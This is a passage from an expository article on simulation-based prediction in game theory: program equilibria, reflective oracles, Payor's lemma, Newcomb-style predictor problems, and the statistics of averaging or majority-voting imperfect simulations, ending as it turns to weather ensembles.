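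To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose one player submits a program that cooperates with some other probability, p. It receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so it cannot arrange to cooperate in one and defect in the other. The grounded program will cooperate with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and the player who switched programs can expect to gain

3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p dollars.

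This increases with p as long as 3(1 − ε) is greater than 1, so the best choice is p = 1. If cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, the condition for equilibrium is

(1 − ε)b ≥ c.

With these payoffs, ε can be as high as 2/3. When ε is 0.05, a program that always cooperates earns $2 and one that always defects earns 15 cents.

Small changes to the rule can make it profitable for an opponent to cooperate less. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent, and notes that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. If the margin is 0.05, an opponent can cooperate 95 percent of the time, still receive full cooperation, and save 5 cents. Against the grounded program, the same opponent would receive cooperation only 95.25 percent of the time, so it would save 5 cents but lose about 14.

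*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the grounded program also forms a cooperative equilibrium with a program of quite different design, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. One drawback of the grounded program is its running time, which *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also mentions. With ε at 0.001, the average chain has 1,000 programs.

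With three players, the method fails. Suppose each program cooperates without simulating anyone with probability 0.05, and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each program then starts 1.9 simulations on average, each of those starts 1.9 more, and the process has only about a 1 in 19 chance of halting.

A program could simulate just one opponent, picked at random, but then it may not know whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three players receive 6 each if all cooperate. If player 2 alone defects, it receives 11. The other two can reduce this to 5 if player 3 also defects and player 1 imposes a penalty on player 2. But when player 1 simulates player 2 and finds a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3 for defecting earlier in the chain.

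Their solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. The real programs count three, so they simulate every player with three shorter lists, which start at 0.31, 0.88 and 0.02. The simulated programs count two, one and zero respectively, and a program that counts zero acts at once. The simulations therefore cannot go more than three levels deep, however many players there are.

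Each program now receives a history of moves, as in a repeated game. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the payoff the others could limit that player to. Without the shared list, they prove this only for special cases, such as games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's actions. They also prove that simulation alone can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share randomness.

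The agents can also both watch the same simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a hypothetical device that simulates both agents playing the prisoner's dilemma and shows them the result before they choose. A single simulation gives them no reason to cooperate, because anyone who has watched it must be in the real game, where defecting is the better choice. So the device also shows the simulated agents a simulation, and so on down, with a 1 percent chance at each level that it doesn't run another.

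An agent that has watched nine nested simulations can't tell whether it is real or whether another pair is watching it. On average the chain has 100 pairs, 99 of them simulated. If every agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection, a simulated agent that defects gains nothing and ruins cooperation in the real game. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, so it can also support unfair outcomes. For instance, one agent could insist on defecting against a cooperator whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

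### Oracles that answer some questions at random

A random end to the chain also makes programs halt in matching pennies, but it doesn't make them good predictors. Suppose that Ann's and Ben's programs each play heads outright 5 percent of the time, and otherwise simulate the opponent and play the best reply to what it did. If a and b are the probabilities that Ann and Ben play heads, then

a = 0.05 + 0.95b

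b = 0.05 + 0.95(1 − a),

so a is about 0.526 and b about 0.501. The simulated Ben and the real Ben make separate random draws, and Ann's simulation matches Ben's actual choice only about half the time.

Those figures are close to the game's Nash equilibrium, the pair of strategies at which neither player gains by changing alone. In matching pennies, both players choose heads with probability exactly 0.5. Fallenstein and colleagues reach this equilibrium exactly with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether another program, M, outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and M may itself query the same oracle. The oracle must return yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer and may choose between them at random.

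The random answer matters in cases such as a program that queries whether it will output 1 with a probability above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

- If the probability were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer yes, and the program would always output 0.
- If the probability were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer no, and the program would always output 1.
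- If the probability is exactly 0.5, the oracle can answer yes half the time, and the program will output 1 half the time.

Only the last case is consistent. The oracle handles the contrarian program by tossing a coin at the threshold, as the school could have done to solve the tutor problem. It gets the program's choice probability right, but a forecast of the choice itself would still be wrong half the time.

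In a game, each player asks the oracle which action has the higher expected payoff. If Ben were more likely to play heads than tails, the oracle would tell Ann to play heads every time. Ben would then play tails every time, contrary to the assumption. When each player plays heads with probability 0.5, both actions have the same expected payoff, so the oracle can randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it.

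The proof that reflective oracles exist does not supply a program that computes their answers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can revise its answers until they settle on the right ones. But there is no general way to tell which revision is the last, and a predictor has to give its forecast by a deadline.

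Fallenstein and colleagues show how to answer a finite list of questions by turning it into a game and getting the answers from its Nash equilibrium. The method works if the programs in those questions query the oracle only about questions on the list, and only a limited number of times. With ten questions about programs that query the oracle at most three times each, the game has 70 players. The method does not give a general oracle with a time limit. If the program that solves the game were on the list, it would have to run itself to the end before finishing, so the argument from lack of time would apply again.

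The agents must also consult the same oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a road and each asks an oracle which side to take. "Both keep left" and "both keep right" are equally good equilibria, so drivers who consult different oracles may get different answers and crash. The 2025 paper describes the assumption of a shared oracle as hard to justify in the real world.

### Agents that predict their own actions

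An agent without the opponent's source code has to learn from what the opponent does. A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis in a set a probability and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. Its predictions become accurate if the true hypothesis is in the set, a condition called the grain of truth.

Jessica calculated that an agent that runs every program in its set takes longer than any one of them, so the set would not include an opponent with the same design. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem by using reflective oracles, which allow an agent's hypotheses to include other agents as powerful as itself.

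Each of these agents predicts its own actions along with its surroundings, and gives higher starting probabilities to possible universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two dissimilar agents, because part of the description of one agent can be reused to describe the other. Each agent therefore treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose.

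In the $1-for-$3 game, suppose the agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the other player will make the same choice. The expected gain is 0.8 × $3 − $1 = $1.40 from cooperating and 0.2 × $3 = $0.60 from defecting, so the agent cooperates. A causal decision theorist would object that the agent's choice doesn't affect the other player's, and that defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does. One-boxers and two-boxers have the same dispute, and the new mathematics doesn't settle it.

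Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the grain-of-truth condition holds, these agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. At that point, each agent's behaviour is nearly the best by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. They define an equilibrium based on the actual correlations separately. Their result shows that unlimited mutual prediction can be consistent, but because the construction uses reflective oracles, it doesn't show how two computers of ordinary speed could do it.

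### Proof without simulation

Programs can also reason about each other without running each other. The AI researcher Andrew Critch applies this idea to agents who can never communicate, such as civilisations too far apart to exchange signals. In many stories about such agents, humanity simulates an alien civilisation that is simulating humanity, and the two reach an agreement through the nested simulations. Critch thinks this is inefficient, because the two sides could instead write arguments or formal proofs about each other. Such arguments can also be nested, but can reach a conclusion without infinite recursion.

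He points to a short result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement "both sides cooperate", and write □x for "x is provable". Suppose each side follows the rule of cooperating if it can prove that □x implies x. The proof that they cooperate takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), because an "if" statement is true whenever its conclusion is.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because anything that provably follows from a provable statement is provable.
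3. □(□x → x) → x, by the rule that both sides follow.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The lemma shows that two agents can each base their choice on the other's without an endless chain. However, each agent needs to know line 3, which is a fact about both of them.

One reader of Critch's argument objects that this leaves out most of the agents that simulation was meant to reach. An agent that cooperates only with those it can prove will cooperate in return will have few partners. Nested simulation is supposed to connect agents that had no connection before, by letting each see how the other behaves and respond in kind. Cooper and colleagues have a similar, practical worry. If the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything about its output, but another program can still run it.

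The reader also concedes that one can hardly simulate an agent about which one can prove nothing. This matters a great deal for civilisations that have never been in contact, since neither has the other's source code, and proof and simulation would both have to start from a guess. Critch suggests asking which norms a very wide range of agents would accept, instead of looking for a particular partner. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as getting consent before entering someone's territory. This requires less knowledge of any one agent, but it still depends on many agents arriving at the same norms, and Critch offers only a first sketch of what those would be. His argument shows that agents can coordinate without nested simulation, but it doesn't show that strangers know enough about each other to do so.

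### When the target has more computing power

An agent can also end up with less money because it reasons about its predictor. Gary Drescher proposed the standard example, "agent simulates predictor", in April 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev presented it the next year in *Example decision theory problem*. The example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor.

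The agent uses this power to simulate the predictor from start to finish. It learns what is in the opaque box, treats the contents as fixed, and takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor can't simulate all of this, but it can work out that the agent will reason this way, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets only $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might still be able to show that the forecast would match its choice. If so, it would take only the opaque box and get $1 million.

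Lewis and Richardson argued that a contrarian with more computing power than its predictor could avoid being predicted. Here the weaker predictor is right, because the agent isn't trying to defy it and the agent's extra power makes its two-boxing easy to predict.

Some readers of Slepnev's post thought the problem was badly specified because it left open what the predictor does if it fails to prove anything about the agent. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a complete version in which the predictor and the agent both search for proofs. It uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that PA is sound. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to the highest payoff, then the next highest, and so on, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

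| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | One-boxes | $1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All proofs in PA | Two-boxes | $1,000 |

The predictor fills the box exactly when PA proves that the agent will one-box. An agent that uses ZFC can prove that the box is filled exactly when it one-boxes. It finds no proof that any action leads to $1,001,000, then finds a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, so it one-boxes.

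When the agent uses PA, it can trace the predictor's whole search and prove what the predictor did. But PA cannot prove that ZFC is sound, so the agent can't use the predictor's reliability to connect the forecast with its own choice. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both pays $1,000. It takes both boxes either way, and the predictor can prove this quickly and leave the box empty.

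A commenter suggests that two-boxing may be correct here, since the agent has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent. Still, the commenter finds it worrying that the agent proves one-boxing would pay nothing and never proves it would pay a million. The example shows that the agent loses because of more searching combined with weaker axioms, not because of computing power alone.

An agent could avoid the loss by deciding before it has simulated the predictor. Suppose the predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes two-boxing if the agent hasn't finished. An agent that chooses one-boxing within N steps will get the million, but it may not have time to prove that it should. If N is a random number 40 bits long, any proof about the game must contain those 40 bits. There are 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) strings of that length, so an agent that searches them one by one is likely to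 take more than N steps. If N is a huge number with a short description, such as 10¹⁰⁰, the proof can be short enough for the agent to find in time.

### Paying to simulate the other player

Often only one side can simulate the other, and doing so costs money. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) imagine Alice deciding whether to let a company's AI assistant manage her $100,000 savings. If the company cooperates, she and the company make $25,000 each. If it defects, it takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Without simulation, the company will probably defect, so Alice keeps her money in the bank.

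Now Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant and learn exactly what it will do. She can't do this every time in equilibrium. If she did, the company would always cooperate, so she would save the fee and trust it blindly, and then the company would defect. In the equilibrium where simulation helps, she simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly, while the company defects 7 percent of the time. Alice's expected gain is $16,250 and the company's is $25,000.

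If the price of simulation fell to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, but the company would defect only 1 percent of the time. How often she simulates depends on what the company would gain by defecting, which hasn't changed. Simulation can help both sides, but in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, it benefits only the simulator, and where cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy, it can harm both.

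These results require Alice to learn the actual choice. If the assistant uses randomness that she cannot predict, she can learn only the probability of each choice by simulating it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to show how much this changes the results. Alice can lend Bob $100,000, and Bob's robot decides what happens to it. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob make $20,000 each. If it defects, Alice loses the $100,000 and Bob gains it. Simulating the robot costs $2,000.

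Suppose Bob submits a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, since Alice would still lend to it. If p is the probability that the robot cooperates, lending gives her an expected profit, in thousands of dollars, of

20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100,

which is positive when p is above 5/6, or about 83.3 percent. Once she has paid for the simulation, the $2,000 is gone either way, so Bob can reduce p almost to that level. But then lending earns her almost nothing, and she can't recover her $2,000. She has no reason to simulate, Bob has no reason to cooperate, and she refuses to lend. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation never helps when the simulated player can observe the simulator's move before acting.

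It can help if Alice can trust Bob partially without the robot detecting it. Suppose partial trust earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and she loses only $25,000 to Bob if it defects. She now prefers full trust only when p is at least 75/85, about 88.2 percent. Bob wants full trust, so he has a reason not to set p any lower. In equilibrium, he usually submits an 88.2 percent robot, but 8 percent of the time he submits one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates the robot and otherwise trusts Bob partially. Her expected profit is about $3,400 and his is about $17,200, although she never learns what the 88.2 percent robot will actually do.

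## When averaging imperfect simulations works

Alice's simulation of the robot was exact, but it gave her only the probability that the robot would cooperate. A predictor that simulates a person usually has the further problem that its copy is inexact. The natural remedy is to run many simulations and combine the results. How much this helps depends on what causes the errors and what the predictor is forecasting.

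### Why a simulated person may choose differently

In one of Neal's examples, a person's choice depends on whether a certain memory comes to mind while they deliberate. Suppose Ruth will two-box if she remembers an argument from an old philosophy lecture, and will otherwise one-box. Whether she remembers it may depend on the exact timing of a few nerve signals. If the predictor's scan gets the timing slightly wrong, the simulated Ruth may not remember the argument and so may one-box, while the real Ruth two-boxes.

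*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) describes how microscopic events could affect decisions. The opening and closing of a neuron's sodium-ion channels normally determines whether the neuron fires. The standard equations of neuroscience treat the opening and closing as random, and chaotic activity in the brain could amplify a small difference until it changed a decision. Nobody knows whether the randomness comes from quantum events or only reflects unmeasured details.

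Better instruments could supply some of those details, but the no-cloning theorem limits what any instrument can copy. The state of a qubit, the simplest quantum system, depends on continuous quantities, but measuring it gives a single bit and loses the rest. Aaronson thinks such a limit matters because people can answer any merely practical objection to copying a brain by imagining better technology, such as brain-scanning nanorobots. He considers it an open question whether the theorem limits how well anyone could predict people.

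A simulation can also go wrong, even with perfect data, if its rules for how neurons behave are too simple. Every run will then contain the same mistake.

### Why the runs have to differ

A deterministic simulation that starts from the same state always ends in the same choice. As Neal points out, taking a majority of such runs makes no sense, because a thousand of them contain no more information than one. The predictor therefore has to add randomness, which represents what it doesn't know.

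Suppose the scan leaves the timing of Ruth's nerve signals uncertain, and she would remember the lecture under 30 percent of the timings that fit the scan. Each run randomly picks one of the timings that fit, so about 30 percent of the simulated Ruths remember the lecture and two-box, and the other 70 percent one-box. The real Ruth may be completely deterministic, in which case the 70 percent describes only the predictor's information about her.

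The random draws must also have the right odds. If the programmers wrongly assume that the memory surfaces 10 percent of the time, more runs will only bring the result closer to 10 percent.

### Three different things to forecast

A predictor might want to know:

- whether Ruth will one-box today
- the probability that she will, which is her choice probability, p
- what share of a large group of people will one-box.

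Averaging works well for estimating p. With the scan as it is, p is 0.7, and the share of runs that end in one-boxing has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 4.6 percentage points for 100 runs and less than half a point for 10,000.

It is less useful for forecasting what Ruth will do today. Write q for the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The random draws in the simulations have no connection with what happens in Ruth's brain, so the accuracy is

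R = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q.

If p is above one half, R rises with q and reaches its maximum, p, when q = 1. If p is below one half, the best q is 0, which gives R = 1 − p. The accuracy can therefore never exceed the larger of p and 1 − p, however many simulations the predictor runs. For Ruth, the figures are:

| Simulations | Chance that the majority one-boxes | Accuracy on Ruth's choice |
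|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.614 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.669 |
| 101 | above 0.999 | 0.700 |

Accuracy rises because the majority of a larger number of simulations more reliably picks the likelier option, and it stops rising once the majority almost always picks it. The predictor then needs more information about Ruth to do better. A finer scan might show that the memory will surface, which would lower p almost to 0 and make her choice easy to predict. But if Ruth uses a quantum coin, perhaps to exploit the predictor's majority rule, no scan will raise the maximum accuracy.

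Aaronson considers a worse possibility, in which there is no p to estimate. The decay of a radioactive atom is unpredictable, but physicists can give its exact probability. People can arguably also give well-calibrated probabilities for the weather, even though it is chaotic. Economists call uncertainty "Knightian" when nobody has a reliable way to assign probabilities. Aaronson speculates that some human choices could be like this, if they depend on quantum details of the universe's initial state that no measurement can reveal. Averaging would still give a stable figure, but the figure would come from the odds the programmers had chosen. He is sceptical of this idea, and offers it as a hypothesis that future discoveries could refute.

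A large group's behaviour can be much easier to forecast than Ruth's choice. If 1,000 people each have a 70 percent chance of one-boxing and choose independently, between 67 and 73 percent will one-box about 19 times in 20. The predictor will usually be within three points on the group, even while getting about 300 of its members wrong. This depends on independence, since a news story that reached everyone could change many of their choices at once.

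A forecast for a group can also be accurate when the forecaster is wrong about everyone in it. In the town whose two communities mostly make opposite choices, a predictor that gives everyone a 50 percent chance of one-boxing will be right about the town's average. But it will get only half of the individual choices right, when it could get 80 percent right if it knew each person's community.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

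The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is greater than one half, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and converges to 1.

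With three simulations that are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

The gain is greater with more simulations. The second row of the table shows the reverse case, in which each simulation is right with probability 0.4.

| Accuracy of each simulation | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
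|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.753 | 0.979 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.247 | 0.021 |

The theorem may seem to contradict the ceiling on accuracy, but it concerns a fixed answer, which each voter has a separate chance of getting right. Suppose 60 percent of a predictor's simulations of a man called Tom end in one-boxing. This could happen in at least three ways:

- Tom is certain to one-box, and each simulation has a 40 percent chance of going wrong. A majority of 101 is right 98 percent of the time.
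- Tom has a 60 percent chance of one-boxing, and the simulations reproduce this chance exactly. A majority of 101 is right just under 60 percent of the time.
- Tom is certain to two-box, but a mistake in the model makes most simulated Toms one-box. A majority of 101 is right 2 percent of the time.

The simulations look the same in every case, so the predictor can't tell from the votes which case it is in. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) make a related point about sampling many answers from one AI model. If the model and the prompt stay fixed, the answers to a given question are independent, as the theorem requires. But if the model is right less than half the time on that question, each extra answer tends to make the majority more likely to be wrong. A user can't detect this from the size of the split, because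 accuracies of 0.4 and 0.6 produce splits of the same sizes.

Taking a majority vote can reduce accuracy even when simulations are right more than half the time on average. Suppose simulations are right 90 percent of the time about half of all people, and 30 percent of the time about the other half. The average is 60 percent, but a majority of three is right 59.4 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right 53.9 percent, and a majority of 101 is right only 50 percent. Adding simulations improves predictions a little for the first half and worsens them a lot for the second.

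The Stanford Encyclopedia entry proposes a condition that rules this out. A voter's accuracy must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short of it by that amount. Larger groups are then more reliable, though not infallible. The example violates the condition because an accuracy of 0.3 is common and 0.7 never occurs.

### When every simulation starts from the same scan

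Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, for example because they heard the same witness or sat in the same hot room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, such common causes usually make voters' errors positively correlated. Simulations of Ruth also have common causes, even if they run on separate computers, because they use the same scan and software.

If we hold the scan fixed, the runs may well be independent. But some scans are misleading, and most runs that start from a misleading scan will be wrong. The entry calls this the "fundamental tension between independence and competence". If we describe the circumstances in enough detail to make the votes independent, some of the circumstances we describe will be ones in which most voters are wrong.

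In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) prove that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and the jurors can think of no innocent explanation. Adding more jurors doesn't help, because they see the same hair. Earlier models of dependence had mostly concluded that moderate correlation slows the approach to certainty, but in this model the limit itself is lower.

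Suppose 85 percent of scans point to the right choice, and each run has an 80 percent chance of reaching the choice its scan points to. A single run is then right 71 percent of the time, the majority of three runs 77.7 percent, and the majority of 11 runs 84.2 percent. More runs from the same scan can't raise accuracy above 85 percent, but a second scan could if its errors had different causes.

Another common model of dependence adds an opinion leader whose view the voters sometimes adopt. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates this model into standard measures of correlation. In a simple version, each simulation adopts the verdict of a shared psychological profile with probability λ and otherwise reaches a verdict of its own. If the profile's verdict and each simulation's own verdict are right 60 percent of the time, the correlation between any two simulations is λ².

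If λ is one half, the correlation is 0.25. Each simulation is right 80 percent of the time when the profile is right and 30 percent of the time when it is wrong. A majority vote among very many simulations is therefore right exactly when the profile is, which is 60 percent of the time, no better than a single simulation. If λ is 0.1, each simulation is still right 54 percent of the time when the profile is wrong, so a majority vote among enough simulations is almost certain to be right. The threshold between these two cases is λ = 1/6, where the correlation is only about 0.03.

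*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews Ladha's work from the early 1990s on correlated votes and notes that majorities with the same pairwise correlations can have very different accuracies. Here are two sets of three simulations in which each simulation is right 60 percent of the time and the correlation between any two in the same set is zero.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
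| All three right | 28% | 12% |
| Exactly two right | 24% | 72% |
| Exactly one right | 48% | 0% |
| None right | 0% | 16% |
| Majority right | 52% | 84% |

The first set wastes many correct verdicts because often only one simulation is right and the others outvote it. This never happens in the second set. Predicting how often a majority will be right requires knowing how the simulations err together in larger groups as well as in pairs.

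### The error of an average

Pairwise correlations are enough if the predictor averages numerical estimates. Suppose it builds n simulated Ruths from different scans and runs each of them many times, so that each gives an estimate of her choice probability. Write the error of simulation i as

b + eᵢ.

The bias b is the error that all the simulations share on average. The remaining errors eᵢ have mean 0 and variance σ². Any two of them have correlation ρ, the error correlation, which measures how much simulations err in the same direction in the same cases.

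The error of the average is b plus the mean of the eᵢ. Since the eᵢ have mean 0, the expected square of this error is b² plus the variance of their mean. The sum of the eᵢ has n variance terms, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariance terms, each ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

So the mean squared error of the average is

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Only the last part shrinks as n grows. For σ = 0.2, the table gives the root mean squared error, which is on the same scale as the probability.

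| Simulations | Independent, no bias | Correlation 0.25, no bias | Correlation 0.25, bias 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.206 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.114 | 0.124 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.101 | 0.113 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.100 | 0.112 |

With a correlation of 0.25 and no bias, ten simulations do about as well as three independent ones, and even an unlimited number would do no better than four independent ones. If the predictor could lower the correlation to 0.1, perhaps by using different kinds of scanner, ten simulations would have an error of 0.087, which is lower than an unlimited number could reach at a correlation of 0.25.

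When the predictor forecasts only Ruth, correlated errors do the same harm as bias. If every scan misses her memory of the lecture, every estimate will be too high, whatever happens with other people. The difference matters when the predictor forecasts the average behaviour of many people. Suppose it runs ten simulations for each of 100 people, where errors for the same person have a correlation of 0.25 and errors for different people are unrelated. The estimates will be too high for some people and too low for others, and the error in the average choice probability falls to about 0.011. Adding a bias of 0.05 raises that error to 0.051, nearly all of it due to the bias.

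Bias is easier to correct, though. If a predictor's forecasts of one-boxing have averaged 75 percent but only 70 percent of people have one-boxed, it can subtract five percentage points from later forecasts. This works as long as the later people resemble the earlier ones. Subtracting a fixed amount doesn't fix errors that are too high for some people and too low for others.

### How much disagreement is a good sign?

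People who recommend combining many different opinions often cite the diversity prediction theorem, which is due to the social scientist Scott Page. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) states it for the mean of a set of estimates:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the estimates − variance of the estimates around their mean.

Page calls the variance of the estimates "diversity". For example, suppose Ruth's choice probability is 0.6 and four simulations estimate it at 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.01. This equals the average squared error of the four estimates, 0.055, minus their variance, 0.045.

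The theorem holds for any set of numbers. The estimates need not be independent, as *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes. Because the theorem is so general, it guarantees only that the squared error of the mean is no greater than the average squared error of the estimates. A predictor that picks one simulation at random would do at least as well, on this measure, by taking the mean, but the mean can still be far from the truth.

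More diversity doesn't always reduce the error of the mean. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that the average error can rise along with the diversity. If the first two estimates in the example change from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.8, the variance rises from 0.045 to 0.085. The average squared error rises by the same amount, so the error of the mean is unchanged.

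Conversely, individual estimates can become more accurate on average without any improvement in their mean. This can happen when the simulations exchange results and all move toward their common mean. The change in average individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance, by an identity in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024). As the estimates move closer together, the variance falls, so average individual error falls even if group error stays the same.

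The theorem is consistent with the formula for the error of an average. Under that formula's assumptions, the variance among a large number of estimates is close to σ²(1 − ρ), the part of the error that averaging removes. The remaining error, b² + ρσ², doesn't affect how far apart the estimates are. A predictor can measure the spread of its simulations before Ruth has chosen, but it can't tell from the spread how wrong their average is.

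A panel can be reliable even when its members disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, yet in 61 percent of such panels at least two advisers are on each side. If a real panel splits much less often than independent advisers would, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracies, that is evidence that its members share errors. This test would not catch the misleading scan, because runs from one scan can split as often as independent votes should. To catch it, the predictor would have to scan Ruth again and see whether the results changed.

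### Mean, median, majority or weights

The mean suits a predictor that estimates a choice probability, provided the errors have no common bias and are not strongly correlated. But a single bad run can distort it. If five simulations give 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0, and the 0 comes from a crash, the mean is 0.54 and the median is 0.65.

The median instead requires that estimates be as likely to be too high as too low. It also requires numerical estimates. If each run reports only "one box" or "two boxes", the median is the majority verdict, so it can't show whether p is 0.55 or 0.95. Where both rules apply, the choice between them may matter little. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) reports average relative errors of 0.20 ± 0.01 for the mean and 0.19 ± 0.01 for the median in economic forecasting contests.

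A majority vote suits a forecast of a single choice if each simulation is right more than half the time and the simulations don't depend too much on each other. How common each choice is also matters. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority rule makes the fewest errors when the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Suppose 90 percent of people like Ruth one-box, and three independent simulations, each right 60 percent of the time, all end in two-boxing. The odds in favour of one-boxing start at 9 to 1, and each simulation divides them by 1.5, leaving about 2.7 to 1. The predictor should therefore still forecast one-boxing, even though all three simulations ended in two-boxing.

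Weighting by past accuracy makes sense when some simulations are better than others. *More, better or different?* (2024) uses a theorem of Hoeffding's to give an example with three jurors whose average accuracy is 0.7. If each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. If two are always right and the third is right 10 percent of the time, the majority is always right. A predictor that knew the individual accuracies could rely on either of the perfect jurors alone. Similarly, a simulation that is right 90 percent of the time outweighs five independent ones that are each right 60 percent of the time and all disagree with it. Alone, it gives odds of 9 to 1 for its answer, while the five together give odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, to 1 for theirs.

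The weights don't have to be perfect. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) finds that they must be correlated with actual competence, and that with good enough weights the theorem holds almost surely. But simulations that differ only in their random draws are equally accurate in the long run, so any differences in their records are luck. Even when simulations differ in more than their random draws, it takes long records to tell which are more accurate. After 100 past cases, an accuracy of 60 percent has a standard error of about five points, so it is hard to distinguish from 70 percent.

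| Rule | What it assumes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | No common bias, and weakly correlated errors | Compare past forecasts with how often people one-boxed, and correlate the errors of different simulations |
| Median | Estimates are as likely to be too high as too low | Count the estimates on each side of the truth, for targets whose true figure is known |
| Majority vote | Accuracy above one half for each kind of case, limited dependence, and two roughly equally common choices | Measure accuracy separately for each kind of person, and see whether more simulations improve it |
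| Weights | Lasting differences in accuracy | Set the weights on some past cases and test them on others |

Two accurate simulations will agree because both are right, so the checks have to compare their errors. Checking a predicted probability is also harder than checking a predicted choice, because Ruth chooses only once and nobody can return her to the same state to see what she does the next time. If she were a computer program, the predictor could run an exact copy repeatedly, with fresh random numbers each time. With people, it can take everyone it gave about a 70 percent chance of one-boxing and check whether about 70 percent of them did. But a predictor that gave everyone in the town of two communities a 50 percent chance would pass this test, so it should also compare its forecasts with the share of people who one-boxed in each community.

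## Evidence from weather ensembles and simulated survey respondents

Since the early 1990s, weather centres have run many imperfect simulations of the same future and checked them against the weather that followed. More recently, social scientists have tried using language models to simulate how particular people would answer survey questions.

### How a weather ensemble works

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) introduced its ensemble, a set of simulations of the same period, in 1992. According to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the centre now runs 51 simulations twice a day, each covering the next 15 days. One starts from the best estimate of the current weather, and the other 50 start from slightly different states that the measurements don't rule out.

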